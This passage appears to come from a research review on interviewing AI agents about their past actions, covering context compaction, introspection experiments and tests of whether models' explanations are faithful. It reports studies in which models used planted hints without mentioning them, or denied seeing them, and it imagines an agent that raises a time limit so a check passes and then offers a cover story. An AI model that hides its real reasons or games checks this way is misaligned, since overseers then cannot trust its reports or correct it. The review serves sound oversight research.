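The engineer's question comes later in the text, so it cannot change these states, whereas a leading question can change what a human witness remembers. The formula also means that another copy with the same weights, given exactly the same text, will compute the same activations apart from small rounding differences. Knowing whether the weights and the text are the same is therefore more useful than knowing whether the respondent is "the same individual". If the developer has updated the model since the run, the engineer is questioning a different respondent, even if the product's name is the same and the log is complete. If the agent handed part of the job to other models, the one that wrote the final report may never have read the error messages.

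### What remains of the episode

In the best case, the full log is still in the agent's context, so the agent can quote the error message, count the restarts and put its commands in order. It may do this less well if the log is very long, since a model's reasoning gets worse as its input grows, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). The activations are also still available, so if the agent has any privileged access to its reasons, this is the situation in which to look for it. But the agent can also read that the page worked afterwards, which may make its decision look better founded than it was.

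Long jobs often outgrow the context. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), widely used programs such as Claude Code and Codex CLI mostly use compaction as the context fills up. They have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the old context and continue from the summary. Other methods, reviewed in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), keep only the most recent entries or delete individual tokens that seem unimportant. In each case, discarded material does not reach the model again unless somebody puts it back.

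*KVMem* (2026) has a short argument for why this can defeat a later question. Call the full history *H* and its summary *C*(*H*). Because the summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

If two different events would produce the same summary, nobody can tell from the summary which one happened. For example, the error message in the checkout job might have mentioned a slow database or an expired certificate, and in either case the summary could read "still failing after restart, raised time limit, now works". An agent that has only the summary has to guess which message it saw, and the obvious guess is a slow database, because that would explain raising the time limit.

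Summaries also tend to lose the details that a critical decision interview is meant to draw out, such as an odd number in an error message. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compaction discards exact values, exceptions and edge cases first, and keeps the broad pattern. Instructions are lost too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that, on average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent that broke a rule late in a job may therefore be right when it says it knew of no such rule, even if the log shows that it was given one. Both the agent's answer and the log are useful, but the interviewer needs to know when the compaction happened to interpret them.

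Sometimes an agent has its commands and their results but not its written reasoning, because the program dropped it to save space or the developer never passes it on to the next step. The agent can still say what it did, but it has to infer its reasons from the commands, as anyone else would. Its activations don't help much, because it computed the original ones from text that included the reasoning. Once the program removes that reasoning, the model has to compute new ones from the shorter text.

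Keeping the agent's written reasoning makes its later answers more consistent with what it wrote at the time, but not necessarily faithful. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, call written reasoning necessary but insufficient, because it is the agent's own report and can differ from what drove its behaviour. They recommend linking each stated intention to the command that followed and its result, so that any mismatch between "said" and "done" is visible.

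Finally, someone may paste the log into a new session. If the text and its layout are identical to the original, this amounts to reopening the old session. More often, they put the log under a heading such as "Here is the record of an agent's work". The model then computes different activations because the text before the log is different, and it may treat the log as someone else's work. This new copy is close to an outside reader, except that it has the same training as the agent and so probably the same habits. It might guess the agent's reasons better than a different model would, simply because it would have done the same thing.

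### Cues and earlier cases

Nearly all of an agent's cues are in the log, so it can easily answer a question about them even if it noticed nothing at the time. If the engineer asks what stood out in the settings file, the agent can reread the file and pick something. A commander watching helmet-camera footage can at least compare it with memory.

An agent can also believe something different from what its context contained. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check the records of agents working on two sets of test tasks, one of them about airline customer service. Agents that failed were 2.7 times as likely as those that succeeded to have lost track of the system's state, for example by acting on something an earlier step had already changed. This is only a correlation, and it relies on a model's reading of the records. Even so, it is a reason to ask an agent what it believed about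 the system at a given step and compare its answer with the log.

Questions about earlier cases work least well on an agent, because it has nothing like the commander's memory of the falling billboard. A model may have read thousands of accounts of failing checkout pages during training, but each one only adjusted its weights slightly and left no memory of reading it. If the engineer asks which earlier case the current one reminded it of, the agent may describe a convincing outage, perhaps even a real one, but it has no episode to recall. The exceptions are cases still in its context and notes from earlier jobs that its program has saved and reloaded.

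A model may be better at describing the general tendencies it learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reviews several studies of this. In one, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. In another, Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices by applying randomly generated weights to the features of each option. The models could report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

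This reverses Ericsson and Simon's advice to ask people about one occasion rather than their habits. "What do you usually do about a timeout error?" may be a better question for an agent than "When did you last see one?", because the weights store habits but not individual occasions. However, the studies concern simple habits that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Lindsey also describes work by Laine and colleagues in which models had to say which of two equally applicable rules they would use, and did only slightly better than chance.

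### Reasons to doubt that a model knows why it acted

The most contested assumption is that the agent has some access to its own processing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls models' self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and gives three reasons to question their faithfulness.

One argument against relying on a model's explanation of its own output is that the model has no access to the process that generated the output. It produces the explanation like any other text, by predicting what comes next, without information about how it made the earlier prediction. A second argument is that asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision, since such requests affect how accurately models answer. A third is that models tend to agree with the person they are talking to and sometimes make things up, so they can give a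 coherent justification for a wrong answer.

The concern that explaining a decision can change it matters when a model explains itself as it answers. It matters much less in an interview after the work is done, because the decision is already in the log. The tendency to agree and invent is a real problem, though people have it too. The most important claim is that an agent has no access to its earlier processing beyond the log. If this is right, interviewing an agent can never be more than a way of reading its log. But how models generate text isn't enough to settle the matter. The process that predicts the next word can also use earlier activations, so experiments are needed to find out whether it picks up anything useful from them.

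Herrewijnen and colleagues are also sceptical of testing an explanation by removing the stated cause and running the model again. Models can give different answers to identical inputs, so a single run proves little. Even a missing comma can change the output, so a change may have nothing to do with the removed content. Models may also answer from what they learned in training instead of using the input. These are good reasons to rerun the checkout job many times with and without the database message, and to try more than one way of removing it, but they don't seem to be reasons to skip the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that an unchanged output after the supposed cause is removed can count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

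### What counts as privileged access

Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a deliberately light definition: a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped to cause the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly say that he has a fever. His temperature caused his answer, but he learned it by reading a thermometer, as anyone in the room could have done.

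An alternative proposal requires introspection to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is close to the comparison with an outside reader, but it usefully limits the reader to no more computation than introspection takes.

Song and colleagues applied their definition to a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, they asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and some for a crazy one. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, largely regardless of the real setting. In a second experiment, a model judging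 its own sentence did no better than a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than chance.

This is strong evidence that the models were judging the style of the text. It is weaker evidence about introspection in general, because temperature is an odd thing to ask about. The program applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network never receives it as an input.

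*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, calls the evidence mixed. In one study it describes, a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. But models trained to predict their own behaviour have outperformed other models trained on the same task. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions a simpler explanation for some apparent self-knowledge, that a model predicts itself well because it resembles itself more than any other model does. If so, a fresh copy of the agent should do as well as the original, and an interviewer can check this by asking both.

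### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, avoided some of these difficulties by changing a model's internal state himself, so that he knew what a correct report would be. He recorded the model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. This left a pattern that represents the word's concept, such as "dust". He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so an outside reader would have had no evidence of the concept.

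Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models Lindsey tested, passed about 20 per cent of the time when he injected the pattern at the best strength and in the best layer. To pass, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injection did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated yes-or-no questions, which suggests that a general bias towards yes does not explain the result. The model also passed 18 per cent of the time when Lindsey told it that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. This is evidence against the possibility that it claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the injected concept.

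These results count against the claim that models have no access to their internal states, but they don't show that a model can report those states reliably in an interview. The model failed on most trials, even though Lindsey had told it in advance that he might inject a thought. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected thought. He also warns that much of what a model adds, such as how intense or unnatural the thought feels, may be made up.

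A further experiment is closer to what an interviewer would want to know. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. Injecting it afterwards had no such effect. The model seems to have checked the word against what it had been about to say, rather than judging only from the text whether "bread" was a sensible answer.

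The model also made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind, when the real reason was the injection. Yet in the same answer it drew on a real internal state to say that it had intended the word. This suggests that an agent's answers to "Did you mean to do that?" and "Why did you do that?" may differ greatly in reliability.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) later found similar effects in Qwen-32B, a model from another developer. The researchers injected concepts into the model's earlier context. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the output. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. An agent that denies noticing something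 may therefore have information that its answer leaves out.

A model may detect a disturbance in its internal states without knowing what it is thinking. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) suggests that models may notice only that something is abnormal, since they cannot reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. Lindsey's results give this some support. When he injected random patterns with no known meaning, the model sometimes reported a thought, but the words it named had no discernible pattern.

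An internal state can evidently affect what a model does without the model mentioning it when asked. The experiments in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) put a model into a state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

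### Which internal states a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this patchiness. They looked for the part of a model's activations that it is in a position to talk about. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* at one token *t* affects the final layer at that token and later ones (*t*′), and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

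*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

This gives a direction in the activations for every single-token word in the model's vocabulary. Each direction tends to make the model say its word at some point. The *J-space* is the space that small combinations of these directions can reach. It holds roughly 25 directions at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

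The J-space is small, but it seems to control what the model reports. In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and it answered soccer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the answer changed to rugby. They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which was only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

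The J-space also carries some unspoken reasoning. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represents "spider" in the J-space before answering eight. If the researchers replace "spider" with "ant", it answers six. This is encouraging for interviews because the states a model can report are sometimes the ones it reasons with.

But a model does not always answer questions about its work through the same route in its network that it used to do the work. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the passage was in French when asked, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. In another experiment, the model had to break lines of text at the right width. The number of characters in a line appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked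 for it, not while the model was simply writing. Altering that number changed the model's answer but not where it broke the lines.

An interviewer can't see which route produced an answer. An agent that correctly says it wraps lines at 46 characters may have worked this out only because it was asked, from information it had been using in a different form. This somewhat resembles the surgeons who could perform steps they did not mention. Gurnee and colleagues call the processing that bypasses the J-space "automatic", but they say it only partly matches what is automatic in people, and they can't predict which tasks will be processed this way. An agent may be least able to explain the steps it has practised most.

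In another experiment, they found pairs of options between which the model had a clear preference, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and started its reply with the option it liked less. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. An agent that finds a decision in its log may likewise defend it, even if nothing in its activations favoured that decision.

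The method can only name concepts that are single tokens, and it produces a list of words without showing how they relate. "Database", "slow" and "limit" might all be on the list even if the model didn't reason from one to the next. Most of the experiments used short prompts, and all used Claude models, which Anthropic makes. Neither this work nor Lindsey's tested whether an agent can say why it took a step in the middle of an hour-long job.

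### Where an agent is the easier respondent

An engineer can question an agent many times from the same starting point, which isn't possible with a fire chief because each retelling of his story affects the next. The engineer can save the checkout agent's session and put the same question to twenty copies that have no access to each other's answers. The engineer can also change the wording or reverse the order of the questions for half of them. Checking whether the same question gets the same answer therefore takes only a few minutes, whereas the reliability of the critical decision method with people is still an open question.

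The log doesn't fade either, so as long as the developer keeps both the log and that version of the model, an interview next year can start from the same text as one today. A fire chief asked about the moments on the ramp can't forget that the sewer then exploded, but the engineer can cut the log off just before the agent raised the time limit and ask the agent what it makes of the situation, so that the result can't influence the answer.

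If twenty copies of the agent all mention the slow database, they might share an internal state that favoured that reason, or they might all have learned in training the same theory of why anyone raises a time limit. Giving the same log to a different model would help to distinguish these explanations. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If the copies give five different reasons for the same change, the engineer should test a reason before acting on it.

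## Tests of questions about cues and reasons

"What did you notice?" and "Why did you do that?" are probably the two most important questions in a critical decision interview. Researchers can check a language model's answers, though not a fire chief's, by adding an item to the model's input, seeing whether its decision changes, and then seeing whether its explanation mentions the item.

### Influence and mention

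In an example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) showed a model a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the sentence didn't settle the matter. They then changed "building" to "greyish building" and ran the model again from scratch. This time it gave a probability of 93.8 per cent to the answer that he was outdoors. It explained that he was sweeping the ground, which sounds reasonable but was also true in the original sentence.

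Sometimes the explanation does mention the item. The same model read about a teacher telling her students to be quiet in a museum, and could not determine whether she wanted them to enjoy the trip. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model classified the statement as contradicted by the text, and its explanation included "exultantly".

If researchers repeat this with many items, each item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Take a made-up example with 100 items:

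| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Did not change the decision | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Siegel and colleagues summarise such a table with a measure they call Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between influence and mention. If *a* and *b* are the two counts in the first row and *c* and *d* the two in the second, then

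φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

The measure is 1 if the explanations mention every influential item and no others, and 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. Here it is (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60), or about 0.41.

Suppose the items are error messages and comments that an engineer planted in copies of the checkout job. An interviewer who had only the agent's explanations would conclude that the 20 influential items it left out had played no part. If one of them was the comment recommending a higher time limit, the engineer would leave it in the settings file, and the next agent might follow it too. The agent also mentioned 10 items that hadn't influenced it, and the interviewer would mistake these for causes. If one of those was the message about a slow database, the engineer might speed up the database to stop the agent from raising the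 time limit, but the agent would keep raising it. In this example, three out of four items that the agent mentioned had influenced it, as had one in three of those it left out.

Earlier tests ignored the second row. They measured the share of decision-changing items that the explanations mentioned, which is 60 per cent here. A model can get a perfect score on such a test by repeating its whole input in every explanation. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that can be high even when the explanations mention nothing. It subtracts from 1 the share of all items that changed the decision but went unmentioned, so the agent above would score 0.80. If only one item in a hundred changes the decision, an agent that never mentions anything scores 0.99.

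Phi-CCT avoids both problems, but it depends heavily on what share of the items is influential. Suppose the agent still mentions 60 per cent of the influential items and 20 per cent of the others, but only one item in a hundred is influential. The correlation drops from 0.41 to about 0.10, and only about 3 per cent of the items the agent mentions had any influence. A real log may be closer to this case, since most of it probably makes no difference to any given decision. In one of Siegel and colleagues' question sets, only 1.4 per cent of the inserted words changed the answer of the model they studied most closely.

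They also told models how long their explanations should be, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". A fuller explanation tends to include more of the influential words but also more of the irrelevant ones. Prompts like "Anything else?" helped the surgeons recall steps they had left out, but an agent may respond to them by adding items that had no effect.

Across the study's 75 models, larger and more capable ones gave more faithful explanations on every measure. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which introduced a forerunner of Phi-CCT, had already found that models mention a word more often when it has more influence, and that this tendency grows with model size. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), two small models, with eight billion parameters each, scored near zero before training improved them.

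However, a model can score well without any access to its own reasons. Siegel and colleagues point out that if a model solves an easy problem in the natural way, and has learned to explain it as a person would, its explanation can be right anyway, much like the fire chief's under Nisbett and Wilson's theory. These tests did not include an outside reader.

### Hints that models use and leave out

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they took problems from the BIG-Bench Hard collection and built a bias into the prompt, such as a positional pattern in the correct answers to the worked examples, or an authority figure who favoured one of the options. The bias systematically shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

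This result predates models trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two such models by planting six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not a sign of honesty. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have denied seeing any hint while using one.

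Young then tried similar hints on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They included claims that a Stanford professor favoured it, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that someone had obtained it from the answer key without authorisation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little relation to model size.

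DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, nearly twice its score in the earlier study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints were easier to notice and put into words, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that his judge counted more responses as acknowledgements. The same model can appear to acknowledge most hints or only a minority of them, depending on how the hints are worded and who judges the responses.

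How the reasoning is marked matters a great deal for the two interview questions. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure accepted any chain of reasoning that contained certain key phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent the rest to a panel of models. For the professor hint, the first method accepted 53.9 per cent of chains and the second 97.3 per cent. The models seem to have nearly always noted the professor's opinion but often presented their answer as if it rested on something else. If so, an interviewer might get a true answer to "What did you notice?" and a misleading one to "Why did you choose that?" This is only an interpretation, and for the hint in the question's metadata the difference was smaller and in the other direction.

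The kind of hint also mattered. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A sensible comment in a settings file is more like a helpful hint than a stolen answer key, so an agent may be least likely to mention ordinary cues of this kind, which are the ones an interviewer most wants to hear about.

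Some of the apparent omissions may not be real ones, because an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the hint's content, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warned. Young counted only changes to the hinted answer, which removes many of these cases but not all. Reordering the options moved the answer to the target 186 times, while the claim about an earlier conversation did so 650 times in the same number of attempts. If many of those 650 changes were unrelated to the claim, the models had nothing to acknowledge in those cases, and the 35.5 per cent figure is too harsh.

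Models acknowledge hints much less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. In a rough count based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but the models were told to select one answer and were not asked to explain it, as they would be in an interview. Still, the summary an agent writes at the end of a job may not list what influenced the work.

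*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a falsehood, since no explanation is complete and a model that doesn't mention the professor may still accurately describe the chemistry it used. But in these tests the hint changes the model's answer, and an engineer who asks why the agent raised the time limit instead of doing something else wants to know what influenced that choice.

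*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives.

### Reasoning before an action and explanation afterwards

An agent usually writes some reasoning before it acts, and it can give another account when questioned later. Siegel and colleagues distinguish between an explanation that correctly describes how a model decided and one that the decision depended on. An account given afterward can be correct, but the decision can't have depended on it. Reasoning written beforehand can fit both descriptions or neither.

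Researchers test whether a decision depended on the written reasoning by changing the reasoning and keeping the question the same. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, did this with an agent built on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. The agent answered a question step by step. A program replaced its first step with a contradictory one, and the agent continued from there. A second model compared the new answer with the original. If they had nearly the same meaning, Khanzadeh counted a violation, because the answer had apparently not depended on that step. The violation rate was 92 per cent for general knowledge, 96 per cent for science and 20 per cent for mathematics.

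Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is often "theater", but the evidence for this is weak. In one case, the program forced the agent to begin by denying that humans cause global warming, and the agent still ended with nearly the same answer as before. It is hard to see this as a fault, because the paper also reports that agents often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to their usual answer. If an agent writes that it has rejected a false premise and then ignores the premise, its written reasoning is accurate.

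The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It describes a set of 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 chains of reasoning, with an overall violation rate of 76.7 per cent. The three separate rates cannot all come from 30 chains. Even after rounding, a rate of 96 per cent requires at least 23 chains, and a rate of 92 per cent requires at least 12 more, which makes at least 35. The experiments also involved answering questions rather than doing long tasks with tools, so they provide little evidence about agents in the usual sense.

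The low rate for mathematics may be relevant to agents. A model can recall a well-known fact about geography regardless of what it wrote in its first step, but it often needs the intermediate results of a calculation. An agent repairing a checkout page may be closer to the mathematics case, because its training can't have included this morning's error messages. If so, its written reasoning may affect its actions more than the figures for general knowledge suggest, though the study didn't test this.

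An agent's earlier reasoning can also become input to its later steps. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, point out that a model answering a single question can give an explanation and discard it, whereas an agent may store what it wrote in memory and reuse it. If the checkout agent writes "the database is slow" at step 10, it may act on that sentence at step 30, even if the sentence was a bad guess about the error message.

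Yuan and colleagues use "faithful" differently. They call a step unfaithful if the information available to the agent at the time doesn't support it, so an unfounded guess that the database is slow would be unfaithful. But if the agent did act on that guess and later says "I thought the database was slow," its self-explanation is faithful in the sense that matters to an interviewer. Similarly, a fire chief who misread the smoke can give an accurate account of his mistake.

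### When a model can state its reasons

The most favourable evidence comes from the study of randomly generated weights that Lindsey reviewed, in which the researchers chose the reasons themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always shopping for a condo. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and a random draw gave every attribute a weight *w* between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

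score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

where *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, adjusted to a common scale. The models saw 50 choices by each character during training but never saw the weights.

After the training, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices per character and used these to estimate the weights it was applying. The estimated weights were close to the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models were not allowed to state a choice first, so they could not work out the weights from their own behaviour. The stated weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

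Common sense doesn't explain this, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had not had the training, the same questions. Their answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models were using. The original model is a good baseline because it has the same general knowledge as the trained one but not the same preferences.

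A correlation of 0.54 is far better than guessing, but the stated weights account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the real ones. Someone who relied on them would have a useful idea of what mattered to the model but would often be wrong about how much it mattered. Training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, close to the best result for people of about 0.80.

The researchers also tested preferences that the models already had, such as which of two cereals they thought Jean Valjean would like. Before the extra training, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. This test is closer to an interviewer's situation, because nobody has instilled random preferences in the checkout agent. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone could probably guess a model's ordinary preferences about cereal easily.

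Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. The training that gave the models their preferences might also have given them a tendency to report those preferences without introspection. This hardly matters to an interviewer as long as the reports are accurate. It matters more that the questions were about standing preferences, which again favours asking an agent about its habits rather than why it did one particular thing.

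Another experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), had a much less favourable result. Researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used several paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the usual school method of adding the columns and carrying the 1.

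Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without them. If so, the two skills may be largely unrelated. The model's explanation is what almost anyone would say, not a lie or a random invention. This matches Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

These two results are compatible. Nobody has written a standard explanation of why Macbeth prefers low ceilings, so a model asked about it had no ready-made answer to give, whereas a model asked about addition could repeat the explanation found in schoolbooks. This suggests that interviewers should be most suspicious of an agent's explanation when it is the textbook one, such as "I raised the time limit because the database was slow", though that explanation may be true. The experiments differ in many other ways,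 so this is only a reasonable guess.

They also asked about different things. The model was wrong about how it had added two numbers, but it would have been right if the researchers had asked which numbers it had added. Similarly, an agent may be right that it used the error message and still be wrong about how it got from the message to the time limit. Questions about cues therefore seem safer than questions about method, although the studies of hints show that models can omit cues too.

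In a harder case, the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. It sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they could find no trace. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that led there. An agent's log shows whether it ran a calculation with a tool, but if the agent says it worked something out without one, the log contains only that claim. Anthropic's method could not routinely settle such questions either, because at the time it captured only part of the model's computation and took several hours of human work to apply to a prompt of a few dozen words.

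### From short questions to long jobs

Nearly all of these experiments involve one short question and one decision, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to an agent that has worked for an hour. Researchers are starting to use less artificial material. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), for example, applies counterfactual experiments to explanations of model behaviour "in the wild". The same design should in principle work for a long job. The engineer could rerun the checkout job with and without the database message, starting from a copy of the session saved just before the agent raised the time limit. Restarting from the beginning would be less informative, because a small early change might lead the agent to act differently and never reach the same decision.

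Long logs also tend to contain repeated information, which causes problems for a test that changes one item at a time. Siegel and colleagues warn that if an input already contains one sufficient reason, adding another will change very little, even if the model gives both equal importance. Suppose the checkout log has three messages about the slow database. Removing any one of them may make no difference, and the test would then wrongly count the agent's mention of that message as a false alarm. The engineer would have to remove all three together, along with any note where the agent had recorded the same conclusion.

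A more basic difference is that the hint studies mostly measure what models mention without being asked, whereas an interviewer asks. Plunkett and colleagues make a similar distinction between what a model reports spontaneously and what it can report. A model that never mentions the professor in its chain of thought might readily admit the influence if asked directly, so the low figures may underestimate what an interview would obtain. They may also overestimate it, because the agent may no longer have the relevant part of its log by the time someone asks, and a question that names an item could lead it to claim an influence that wasn't there.

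Even the better scores come from questions on which a model has no obvious reason to hide anything. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense problems, where the reasoning that gets the right answer is usually reasoning that a person would approve of. They caution that results on such problems could overstate how faithful models are when the real reason is one that people would object to. An agent that raised the time limit to make an automatic check pass, without fixing the underlying fault, has such a reason, and it could give the slow database as its explanation instead.

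## Tests of hypothetical questions

An engineer who suspects that the slow database is a cover story can ask the checkout agent what it would have done if no error message had mentioned the database. Fire commanders get similar questions near the end of a critical decision interview. Suppose the interviewer had asked the tanker chief what he would have done if the truck had split in half. He might have said he would have kept his crews further back, because a truck split that way is more likely to explode. The interviewer would have learned what the chief expected to happen and why the shape of the rupture mattered to him.

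The chief never faced that situation, so his answer is an inference about what he would have done, which doesn't count as a memory by Ericsson and Simon's standards. Nobody can check the answer either, so the interviewer can only use it as a clue to his reasons.

With the agent, the engineer can remove the message from the log and see what happens. This tests the agent's prediction that it "would have left the time limit alone." Ordinary explanations can be tested too. If the agent says it raised the time limit because the database was slow, anyone can infer what it would do in jobs where the database is fine, and check. Such predictions have been fairly accurate when someone else made them from a model's explanation, but much less accurate when the model had to make them itself.

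### Predicting a model from its explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this idea counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question and a model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model would answer a different question or says there is no way to tell. A good explanation must be general, so that people can infer something about new cases, and precise, so that their inferences are correct. "I considered all the evidence" is not general, because it implies nothing about the next job. "I raise the time limit whenever a message mentions the database" is general, but it is precise only if the agent really does that.

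They measured how often the predictions were right when the person had the explanation. But a model that answers yes to almost everything is easy to predict whatever it says about itself. For this reason, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had each observer predict the model's answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

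NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Suppose an observer predicts what the checkout agent will do in 100 altered jobs, and is right about 70 of them without the agent's explanation and 79 with it. The explanation added nine of a possible 30 percentage points, so it closed 30 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy. If the observer had been right about 90 jobs without it, the same nine points would have closed 90 per cent of the gap. A score of zero on this measure means the explanation made no difference, and a negative score means the observer did better without it.

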